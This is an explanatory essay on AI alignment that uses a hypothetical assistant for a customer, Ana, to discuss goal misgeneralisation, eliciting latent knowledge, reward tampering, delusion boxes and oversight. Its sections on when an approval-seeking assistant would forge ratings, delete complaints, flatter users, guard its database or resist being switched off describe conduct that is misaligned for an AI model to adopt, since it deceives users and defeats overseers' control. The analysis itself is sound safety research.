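Suppose the company has collected 10,000 jobs, and Ana has marked each one as helpful or unhelpful but was mistaken about 100 of them. The concept "what Ana approves" fits all 10,000 labels, while "what helps Ana" misses the 100 mistaken ones. A learner that treated every label as certain would have to reject "what helps Ana", so assume the learner allows a 1% chance that any label is wrong, whichever concept is correct. A concept then gives probability 0.99 to each label it fits and 0.01 to each label it misses.

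The 9,900 labels on which the two concepts agree cancel out. On each of the other 100, approval is ahead by a factor of 0.99/0.01, or 99. Over all of them the factor is 99¹⁰⁰, and taking logarithms gives

100 × ln 99 ≈ 460 nats ≈ 663 bits.

Nats and bits are units for the same quantity, with nats using natural logarithms and bits using logarithms to base 2. To end up favouring "what helps Ana", the learner would have to start out favouring it by odds of more than 2⁶⁶³ to 1. It could do so by favouring short descriptions, with each additional bit halving a concept's initial probability. "What helps Ana" would then need a description at least 663 bits shorter than that of "what Ana approves". This is only about 83 characters of ordinary computer text, but there is no obvious reason why what helps Ana should be even that much easier to describe than what she approves.

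The calculation assumes that Ana's mistakes are predictable. If she sometimes hits the wrong button at random, those slips can't be predicted from the job, so a concept of what she approves will miss those labels too. With 60 predictable mistakes and 40 slips, the gap shrinks to 60 × ln 99, which is still large at about 276 nats, or 398 bits.

People often make predictable mistakes because they hold false beliefs about what is good for them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will get it for them. Ana may think insurers respect long letters. If they don't, she will overrate every long letter, and the assistant can learn to write them.

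Ana's wrong ratings push the assistant's goal away from what is good for her and towards signs of approval, but they don't help the learner decide between her and the thief, because "what Ana approves" and "what whoever is rating approves" both fit all 10,000 labels.

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, starts from one setting of the parameters and makes many small changes that reduce the loss. It doesn't weigh a list of concepts against each other as exact Bayesian inference would, so the result can depend on where it started, on what the network learned early and on when the developers stopped. The network could also learn "what helps Ana" and memorise the exceptions. Specifying which 100 cases out of 10,000 are exceptions takes about 800 bits. An ideal learner that prefers short descriptions would count all 800 against this solution, but a network with billions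 of parameters has plenty of room for them. The 663 bits therefore measure how strongly the data favour approval for an ideal learner, although a real network might still learn the other concept.

### An agent that has to work out what its reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, study a formal, idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations. Suppose people give it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what that something is. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues write that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

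For Ana's assistant, the distal account of the ratings is that they indicate how well off she is. The proximal account is that getting good ratings was itself the goal. No observation can count against the proximal account, because every good rating fits it. The distal account is easier to refute, since the five-star rating for the bad chair is evidence against it. Even perfectly accurate ratings would only have fit both accounts equally well.

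Cohen and colleagues claim this result only "given a few assumptions", for an agent that has a learned goal and plans in an environment it doesn't fully know. Their argument seems to need an agent that treats its own goal as something still to be discovered and includes the proximal account among its hypotheses. It would not seem to cover an assistant that had picked up the habit of helping Ana and formed no hypotheses about what its ratings meant. The ambiguity would also matter much less if the agent started out with a very strong preference for distal accounts. How the idealised agent responds to the ambiguity once it can control its own reward depends on its capability.

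### The direct translator and the human simulator

The same two readings appear in a system with a more familiar design. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good to them. But footage also looks good if the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

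The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the footage so well. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can grade its answers only in simple situations, where they are confident about what happened. They have to hope it will also answer honestly about plans too complicated for them to follow.

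Two quite different reporters do equally well at this:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position (x, y, z), the direct translator finds the diamond's position and says whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator ignores most of that picture. It takes the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

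In the graded cases, people's conclusions are true, so the reporters give the same answers and have identical loss. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. If the graders ever make a mistake, the human simulator gets lower loss because it copies the mistake.

Suppose the question is whether Ana is better off. A direct translator would use the assistant's estimate of the condition of her back, while a human simulator would predict what she would say after reading the letter and sitting in the chair. An assistant that scored its plans like the human simulator would be pursuing her good opinion. The comparison holds to the extent that the assistant learns to score plans from human judgements, as a reporter learns to answer questions. It isn't exact, because a reporter need not have a goal.

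Simplicity may not break the tie in favour of the direct translator, even though the predictor has already modelled the situation and reading off the answer sounds easier than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models every cell, while the people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. A human simulator needs only people's rules for how the objects behave, and those grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, imitating people could be both simpler and quicker than translating.

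A human simulator may be even easier to learn in practice, because a good predictor already contains a model of how people behave. If the predictor and the reporter are trained together, Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that the reporter will reuse this model. Ana's assistant will similarly have learned to predict her reactions whatever its goal is, because they make up most of what it receives.

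The same goes for concepts that a network learns by predicting text. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses the concept of a tree as an example. Learning the procedure people actually use to recognise trees helps a network predict what they write, but a good enough fake can pass as a tree under that procedure. Knowing what really is a tree helps less, because people will call the fake a tree anyway.

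The essay allows that the honest concept may have a short description. It credits Collin Burns with the argument that a list of correct answers to questions people can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would in theory distinguish what is true from what people believe. Such a list might not take many bits. But a concept with a short description can require a huge amount of computation, and a neural network may find it very hard to learn. So even if "what helps Ana" were 663 bits shorter in principle, a real network might not find it easier to learn. The essay's remaining case for optimism is largely that some human concepts may also be natural ones for an AI's own model of the world. People are better candidates for this than most things, since supposing that Ana exists explains so much of what the assistant sees.

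Christiano and colleagues regard mistaken labels as a less fundamental obstacle than inductive bias. If a learner already favoured the direct translator and needed 10,000 examples to learn it, it could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Ana's error rate in the example is much higher, at 1 in 100. If the learner needed a billion examples, the rate would have to be around one in a billion, which they think careful graders could potentially reach. They suggest training AI critics to point out how a grader might be wrong, and counting only the judgements about which graders remain confident, which is much more careful than collecting a customer's star rating after physiotherapy.

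Changing the inductive bias deliberately is also hard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can also get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. It picks one of the situations that fit the footage and answers as if that situation were real, so its answers vary more without becoming more honest.

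These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a training method fails, so their counterexamples don't indicate how often it would fail in ordinary use. In 2021, they thought many promising approaches were still unexplored, and that a combination of imperfect methods might plausibly work for more straightforward cases. But they thought those methods would almost certainly break down for large models that have learned to plan internally.

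### Agents that learned the wrong goal

By 2022, researchers had found trained agents that had learned an unintended concept that fit their training as well as the intended one. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues that comes closest to Ana's case, an agent chose whom to follow.

The agent moved through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It had to visit the spheres in an order that it didn't know and that changed each episode. It received a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative reward for reaching a wrong one. During training, the landscape sometimes contained an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared. It was never rewarded for following the bot, but it was also trained separately to predict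 where the bot was, which may have made the bot unusually easy to learn about.

The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following it and accumulated more and more negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent could observe its rewards, so in principle it could have noticed that following the anti-expert was lowering them.

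"Follow the one who knows the way" and "follow the partner" had led to the same behaviour in training, and the agent's behaviour in the test fitted "follow the partner". Ana's assistant would treat the thief the same way if its concept were about whoever types. The agent had no concept of a person and no idea that anyone might deceive it. But its feedback was correct throughout, and nobody had designed the experiment to produce this failure, which Shah and colleagues say they found "in the wild".

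Turning the agent's view upside down instead left it stuck near the top of the map. An agent that has lost its skills does little damage, and better training may restore them. Ngo and colleagues warn that the usual remedies may not help when the goal is wrong. If the part of a planning system that predicts reward is biased, improving the part that predicts what happens next can make matters worse, because the system will then pursue the wrong goal more competently.

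Langosco and colleagues' agent that ran past coins is still a standard illustration. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent had received its reward in training if and only if it collected the coin. Langosco and colleagues also demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in a maze and in a game of keys and chests. When Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with more varied training, the agent no longer learned the wrong goal.

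An AI can learn the wrong concept even when the training data distinguishes it from the right one. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields, and so missed apples that an agent trained on 200 steps would have collected. The 25-step agent had earned points for apples in training and never for shields, so it had the information it needed to learn the right goal, but the wrong goal performed well enough. An agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one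 trained on 200.

A few stray cases in training might therefore not be enough to settle which concept Ana's assistant learns. Perhaps her sister once borrowed the laptop to have a letter written, and Ana marked the letter as unhelpful. A concept that gets this one case wrong and 9,999 others right still has a very low loss.

The failure doesn't require reward either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt with ten worked arithmetic examples. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. It correctly handled problems with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?"

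The cause is harder to establish when people supply the feedback. Shah and colleagues give another example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model might have learned to be informative whatever the question, because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the raters might have approved of the advice. Shah and colleagues leave open whether this was goal misgeneralisation. If Ana's assistant obeyed the thief, her company could also struggle to tell whether the cause was bad ratings or training that fit two concepts equally well.

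These experiments don't show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it, and they suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed during training lead to goal misgeneralisation when they change. Ana's developers would learn much more from that fraction than from another example.

### Turner's objection

The agent had been trained by reward, but it kept following the anti-expert even though it could observe its reward falling. Getting reward was evidently not its main goal, which fits Alex Turner's argument that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal.

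In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In his example, an agent earns reward by eating pizza, and a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza. In Ana's case, it would choose five stars without a physiotherapy appointment over an appointment without stars.

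Turner argues that the pizza eater's reward strengthens thoughts like taking a bite when a slice is near, but doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. Similarly, training on Ana's stars could produce an assistant that is excellent at dealing with insurers but never considers stars.

This is a good reply to the argument that a system trained by reward must want reward. It also limits how far Cohen and colleagues' result applies to actual systems. Their agent weighs accounts of what its rewards mean because they define it that way, but an assistant shaped in the way Turner describes might never weigh such accounts.

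In a 2023 note, Turner limits this objection to model-free policy gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of actions directly, without a learned model of what the actions lead to. The objection therefore doesn't cover PlaNet, which compares plans by the reward it predicts for them. Thoughts about reward might also arise in other ways. A capable system that understands how its developers train it could come to think "do what will get a high rating". That thought would come before high ratings at least as reliably as any thought about Ana's back, so training would strengthen it too.

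But even if Turner is right that Ana's assistant has no interest in stars, her stars still strengthened something. It could have been "find out what this woman needs", "do what the text asks" or "look after the account holder", since all three would have been active just before she clicked. An assistant with any of them would choose the appointment over the stars, so none of them makes it a reward optimizer. If the thief logs in and asks for an appointment in his own name, the assistant that does what the text asks will book it for him, even though it doesn't care how many stars he gives.

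## Why greater capability could separate the concept from the people

So far, somebody else has had to change Ana's circumstances before the assistant's concept came apart from her. A more capable assistant could make such changes itself. It might write its own ratings into the database, or install a program that types easy requests into its instruction box. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

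1. The assistant's goal rests on a proxy feature, such as Ana's ratings or her typed text, and not on Ana.
2. The assistant can control that feature.
3. Controlling the feature satisfies the goal better than helping Ana does.
4. The assistant considers a wide enough range of plans to discover this.
5. Nothing else in its motives or its surroundings stops it.

If all five premises are true, the assistant takes control of the feature, and its plans no longer take account of Ana's good. The argument needs all five, so someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion only about 33%. But greater capability makes control easier and widens the search for plans, so the same person should give a higher figure for a stronger system.

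### One goal at two levels of skill

Suppose the assistant expects approval of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, for helping Ana with a job. It could instead try to take control of the rating, which would give it 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the probability of success is p, the expected approval from trying is also p. An assistant that seeks only approval therefore helps Ana while p is below 0.90 and tries to take control once p is above 0.90.

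An assistant that cares about Ana's actual good instead compares what each option is worth to her. If its help is also worth 0.90 to her, and a forged rating is worth nothing to her whether or not the forgery works, the assistant compares 0.90 with 0, and p doesn't affect its choice.

| Chance that control succeeds (p) | Approval from helping | Expected approval from control | Approval-seeker | Assistant that cares about Ana |
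|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Helps | Helps |
| 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | Helps | Helps |
| 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Takes control | Helps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Takes control | Helps |

The approval-seeker's goal is approval in every row, both when it writes honest letters and later when it forges the stars.

This limits what the company can learn from good behaviour. A tester who watches 10,000 jobs at p = 0.30 will see 10,000 helpful letters from either assistant. As with any two tied concepts, the record doesn't change the relative probability of the two goals. It does show that the assistant is skilled, and it rules out assistants that would forge ratings at poor odds.

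The assistant acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An overconfident assistant might try a forgery when the true p is 0.30 and fail, and the company would discover its goal while the damage was still small. An assistant with accurate estimates would not give the company this warning. The value of p also depends on more than the assistant's skill, and could jump from 0.30 to 0.99 when the company gives it a database login for looking up old invoices.

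### Drives that happen to line up with helping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar distinction in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contrast an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one that has stranger drives, which merely line up with helpfulness under typical conditions, and that would prefer other conditions even more. Both AIs are helpful in typical cases, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for the difference in unusual and high-pressure ones.

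Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" early humans to pass on their genes, and they did so fairly well. But people acquired wants that had led to children in ancestral conditions, such as the desire for sex. Birth control let them satisfy that desire without having children, and birth rates collapsed. If Anyone Builds It adds that sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, and hardly anyone queued up. In an online poll that Yudkowsky and Soares ran, about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said they would not pay $1 to have a million children born with one of their chromosomes, though the two advise against taking the poll too seriously.

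The analogy fits the threshold example well because birth control made it easier for people to have sex without having the children that natural selection had favoured, but didn't change what people wanted. Similarly, the approval-seeker forges Ana's ratings once it is able to, without acquiring any new desire.

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape how an AI learns. He prefers to compare it to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely keep both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the breeding programme, he thinks it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

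*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops this objection using dogs. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay adds that breeders must wait for a lucky mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter after every example, so gradient descent should be better at removing unwanted behaviour.

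But the essay leaves open what dogs would do if they became superintelligent. They might replace people with superhumanly good owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human could. They would do this because the replacements fit their concept of an owner better, not out of hostility towards humans, just as an assistant that serves "whoever is the customer" may prefer Ben to Ana. The essay suggests breeding for intelligence and deeper concern for humans together, pausing often to check both.

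Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that selection only affects traits that influence what gets selected. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage left them easy for humans to see. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs got pugs with breathing problems. Developers likewise select for the behaviour they measure, and a network can vary in many other ways. Critics point out that gradient descent seems to favour simple functions, so unmeasured traits don't vary freely, though the simplest function need not be the right one.

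I expect the threshold to matter more here than the comparison with either animal. Breeders can select against biting because they can see which dogs bite. At p = 0.30, the approval-seeker never forges a star, so the company has nothing to select against. The careful breeders Christiano imagines would need tests in which forgery seems almost certain to succeed but does no harm. Such tests become harder to build as the assistant gets better at recognising them.

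Language models also differ from evolved animals in starting with a great deal of human writing. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, thinks that learning concepts such as helpfulness and honesty so early makes them more likely to shape an AI's motives, though he accepts that an AI can understand a concept without being moved by it. The analogy with evolution can't be used to estimate how often understanding a concept leads to caring about it, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. The analogy does show that a drive can stop producing the result it was selected for when abilities grow, but not how likely this is for a system whose developers choose its training.

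### Ways to control a proxy

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the ways in which an agent could control its reward. They divide the process that produces reward into a reward function, usually a program that turns information into a number, and the inputs that supply the information. This gives two main kinds of tampering, one of which has an important variety of its own:

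- Reward function tampering changes the program, as when Ana's assistant makes one star count as five.
- Feedback tampering is the variety of reward function tampering in which the agent interferes with how people train or correct the program. If the company adjusts its scoring in response to Ana's complaints, the assistant deletes her complaints.
- Input tampering leaves the program alone and gives it false information, as when the assistant clicks on the stars itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, which lets it appear to have arrived without going anywhere.

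They don't count every undeserved reward as tampering. For example, an assistant that writes long letters because Ana overrates them doesn't change the rating process. It can do this without unusual ability and at any value of p.

Their categories concern reward, but an AI could exploit other proxy features in similar ways. An assistant whose goal is to satisfy the text in its instruction box, rather than to get stars, could type the requests itself or shorten Ana's before carrying them out.

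The company could try to put these features out of reach by isolating or encrypting the reward process. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to keep working as agents become more capable, since they may find a way around most defences. Ana is also part of the process, and nobody can encrypt her. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' moods to get more likes. An assistant could similarly influence Ana's ratings by flattering her, without touching any software.

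Still, locks don't have to be perfect to be useful. In the example, a lock that keeps p at 0.85 is enough to keep the approval-seeker writing letters. But p is hard for the company to estimate, because the assistant may be better than the company's engineers at finding weaknesses.

### The delusion box

It may seem odd that an agent would deliberately deceive its own senses. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study when it would do so. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. Between the agent and the world they place a delusion box, which is a function d that turns the real observation oᵉ into the observation the agent receives:

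o = d(oᵉ).

At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for the box to run. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they value:

- The reinforcement learner values reward, which is part of what it observes. It programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step.
- The goal-seeker values observing that it has reached a goal, and the sooner the better. It uses the box to produce that observation early.
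- The prediction-seeker values predicting its next observation correctly. It has the box produce something monotonous.
- The knowledge-seeker values observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It doesn't consistently use the box, because its own program can't teach it much about the world.

For the reinforcement learner, the reasoning is close to the example with Ana. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent generously assumes that a world without a box would give it full reward. So the agent will use the box no later than the point at which

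P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.90, this is about 0.909. The approval-seeker's threshold was 0.90, and the difference comes entirely from the generous assumption about worlds without a box.

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs, and their set-up assumes most of the five premises. The agents value only what they observe. The box exists and does exactly what they tell it. They plan without any limit on computation, and their past exploration has made them confident enough in the box. Nothing in the outside world can read the program the agents give the box, so no overseer can object. Under these assumptions, control beats honest work for three of the four goals. This is good support for the third premise but no evidence that a real assistant would satisfy the others.

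Ring and Orseau also point out that two of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, have to replace what they see of the world to fool themselves. The third, the reinforcement learner, can replace the reward alone and still see everything else. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about real designs. An agent that shares its observations with its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs the information. Ana's assistant has less reason to keep the ratings accurate, because it can forge one and still read her messages.

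The way people write reward functions also makes control look attractive. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a formal model in which a reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Five forged stars would then earn the same reward as five honest ones. The model also assumes that, given what the designers truly want, the proxy they choose is independent of the environment. Ana's company similarly chose star ratings because of what it wanted for her, without considering whether its database had a weak password.

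The knowledge-seeker shows that some goals give an agent no reason to tamper. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a more general way to avoid the delusion box: define the agent's utility over its model of the environment instead of over its inputs. An assistant that scores plans by its estimate of the condition of Ana's back gains nothing from forged stars, because it knows that her back is no better. Hibbard acknowledges that the model must be accurate, but notes that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

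Hibbard's proposal would not by itself tie the goal to Ana, since "whoever is typing" is in the assistant's model of the world too.

Ring and Orseau most clearly assume the premise about search, since their planner is unlimited. An assistant that only chooses the best of ten drafts of a letter will never come across a plan to edit the database. If Alex Turner is right about how reward shapes a system, an assistant trained on Ana's stars may not think about ratings either, however good it becomes at its job. Everitt and colleagues make no detailed assumptions about the reasoning tampering would require, but they argue that people can easily see how such exploits would raise an agent's reward, so nothing in principle prevents an advanced system from seeing it too.

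Customers will also pay for an assistant that searches widely enough to find an obscure clause in the insurer's policy or an open appointment at a clinic in the next town. The company would have to make the assistant inventive at everything except finding ways to raise its own ratings.

### Agents that leave their reward alone

Capability does not lead to tampering in every formal agent. Everitt and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent is meant to collect diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent itself switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

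An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues compare it with agents that evaluate their plans differently:

- One agent scores future states by the reward function it has now, and expects its later self to act on whatever function it has by then. It avoids the user, so as to keep its function, and goes on collecting rocks.
- Another also scores future states by its current function, but plans as though that function would never change. It neither avoids the user nor touches the other squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds.
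- A third treats what the user does as evidence about which rewards the user intended. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes straight there to find out and then collects diamonds.

The two agents that end up collecting diamonds don't become more inclined to tamper as they become more capable, because tampering wouldn't help them achieve their goals. Everitt and colleagues prove such claims using causal diagrams. If no chain of causes leads from an agent's action through its reward function to the rewards it is planning for, the agent has no reason to change the function. If there is such a chain, the agent may have a reason to tamper, but the diagram doesn't prove that it does.

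These results depend on three assumptions, though not all three are needed for every agent. The reward function must not affect the world directly, must not tell the agent anything about how the world works, and must score the state of the world, not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues describe realistic ways these assumptions could fail. For example, if others can see an agent's reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

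Fixing one kind of tampering may still leave Ana with another. An assistant that judges every plan by the current rule for turning stars into reward has no reason to change that rule, but forged stars still score well under it. To deal with false inputs, Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's proposal and base the reward on what the agent believes. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Someone also still has to specify a good reward function.

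The analysis also concerns agents that optimise the objectives their designers gave them. Its guarantees would not apply to a network that learned a different goal in training. So these results show that greater capability need not separate a goal from what it was meant to be about, but they don't show that the usual way of training an assistant produces the right kind of goal.

### Several proxies at once

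Ana's assistant might care about her ratings, a cheerful tone in her messages, confirmed appointments and fewer complaints about pain. Helping Ana would improve all four, while forging her ratings would improve only the ratings.

Suppose the assistant wants all four features at once and gets nothing if it controls only some of them. If each attempt at control succeeds independently with probability 0.95, all four succeed with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. That is below 0.90, so the assistant keeps helping, though one that cared only about stars would already have switched. The assistant that wants all four switches when each attempt's probability of success reaches about 0.974.

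So using several proxies delays the switch, perhaps not by much, but doesn't prevent it. Someone with full control of Ana's laptop can probably produce the ratings, the cheerful messages and the silence about pain together, so the four attempts aren't really independent. *If Anyone Builds It* describes helpful behaviour as a balance between many drives. That balance depends on the drives, the AI's intelligence and its control over its inputs, so a more capable AI may settle into a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with modern diets, which differ wildly from our ancestors'.

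The objection is much stronger if one of the drives is about Ana herself. If the assistant's goal gives her actual good a weight of w and approval a weight of 1 − w, helping still scores 0.90, while control scores (1 − w)p. With w at 0.05, the assistant switches to control only when p exceeds about 0.947. With w at 0.10 or more, control never scores higher than helping, even when success is certain.

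But this concern protects Ana only because control earns so little extra. Suppose the assistant can also invent jobs and rate itself on them, so that successful control earns 10 instead of 1. With w still at 0.10, control scores 9p, and the assistant switches to it as soon as p is above 0.10. A small amount of concern therefore protects Ana only if there is a limit to how much the assistant can gain on its other drives by ignoring her.

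### When the company is watching

In the original example, a failed attempt earned 0. If the company punishes failure, so that it earns −L, the approval-seeker takes control only when p − (1 − p)L is above 0.90. The switch then comes at

p = (0.90 + L) / (1 + L).

A penalty of 1 moves the switch from 0.90 to 0.95, a penalty of 9 to 0.99, and a penalty of 99 to 0.999. Oversight can therefore be very effective against an assistant whose attempts would often fail, but no finite penalty moves the switch to 1.

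Lenient oversight has the opposite effect. Suppose Ana has 100 jobs left. A successful forgery earns full marks on all of them, while a failed one earns 0 on the current job and has no other consequences. Helping throughout earns 90. If a forgery succeeds with probability p, trying once and going back to helping after a failure earns 100p + 89.1(1 − p), which is more than 90 once p is above about 0.08. The original threshold of 0.90 assumed that a failed attempt would leave the assistant with nothing, and few companies would be that strict after a first offence.

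Training the assistant after catching it may also teach it to avoid only the kinds of misbehaviour that developers can catch. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a ratchet in which developers catch some misbehaviour, train against it and carry on, and may eventually stop seeing any. A company that stopped using an assistant after the first forgery would avoid this, but it would lose the product.

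### Giving the assistant what it wants

Stars cost the company nothing, so if the assistant wants five for every job, the company could give them, and the assistant would have little reason to take them by force.

Redwood Research recommends that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. In its main example, developers give the AI full reward after each task unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. In Ana's case, if the company guarantees approval of 0.99, the approval-seeker won't risk a forgery unless p is above 0.99. Everitt and colleagues note the limiting case in a footnote, where an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

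Such an agent would also have no reward-based reason to do its job, so Redwood Research includes a bonus. Redwood expects that guaranteed reward might make an AI lazier, though a little further training might correct this. But an AI that partly wants to help may do so more sincerely when it isn't worrying about its score.

An AI could also value a sure thing more than the threshold example assumes. If the approval-seeker valued approval by its square root, helping would be worth √0.90, and the switch would move from 0.90 to about 0.949. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to prefer, for instance, $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, in the hope that a misaligned AI of this kind would accept modest payments instead of attempting a rebellion that was unlikely to succeed. In an online discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, a commenter doubts that current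 techniques could make risk aversion carry over to superintelligence. The reply is that this is uncertain, but the chances are good enough to make it worth pursuing.

Redwood Research says that an AI satisfied with the rewards its developers provide would still try to take over if it was more confident of succeeding than of the developers continuing to provide them. It therefore doesn't regard providing rewards as a permanent solution for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. The method may also backfire if the AI has other wants. If 90% of an AI's motivation is for rewards that are easy to provide and 10% is for power, satisfying the first may leave the desire for power to determine its behavior.

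Even the desire for stars is easy to satisfy only if the assistant wants five stars for its current job, which the company can give it. An assistant that wants to be as sure as possible of five stars on every future job can always become a little more certain, by guarding the database, securing its power supply or making sure that nobody can switch it off.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion when they let the environment alter their agents' code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement learner that can give itself full reward behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only a change to itself can lower its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports a more alarming version from Michael Cohen and his colleagues, who conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would outcompete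 people for resources such as energy. Whether Ana's assistant would be satisfied with few resources therefore depends on whether it aims to get the stars or to be certain of getting them, and its ordinary work for her would have provided little evidence of which.

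## Who counts when people can be altered, copied or imitated

Suppose training goes well, and the assistant's goal is about people. It then treats star ratings and typed text only as evidence, so it gains nothing by forging them. But every customer in its training was a living person with one body, and the assistant could do little to change what any of them wanted. A superhuman successor could alter Ana's wishes, run a copy of her on a computer, or build something that is delighted with whatever it gets. Training never showed whether the altered Ana, the copy or the new creation counts among the people the system helps, and the answer depends on what the system takes a human to be.

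| What "human" means to the system | Ana with altered wishes | A digitised copy of Ana | An artificial being made to be pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living member of the species | Yes | No | No |
| A mind that thinks and feels as people do | Yes, unless the changes go very deep | Yes, if the copy feels anything | Only if its maker gave it such a mind |
| Anything that talks and acts like a person | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it was built to |
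| One of the particular people alive today | Disputed | Disputed | No |

All four concepts give the same result for every customer seen in training, but none is clearly right about the new cases. The species concept excludes a digitised copy of a person even if the copy can suffer, and "anything that talks and acts like a person" includes a chatbot that feels nothing.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* considers the hope that a superintelligence might care slightly about people, and so spend perhaps a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could satisfy those words in many ways. It might keep a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, or digitise everyone's brain and leave the results in a simulation. It might also count all life forms as people, nearly equally,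 and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They give these as examples, not predictions, and don't expect an AI to get even this close to caring about people.

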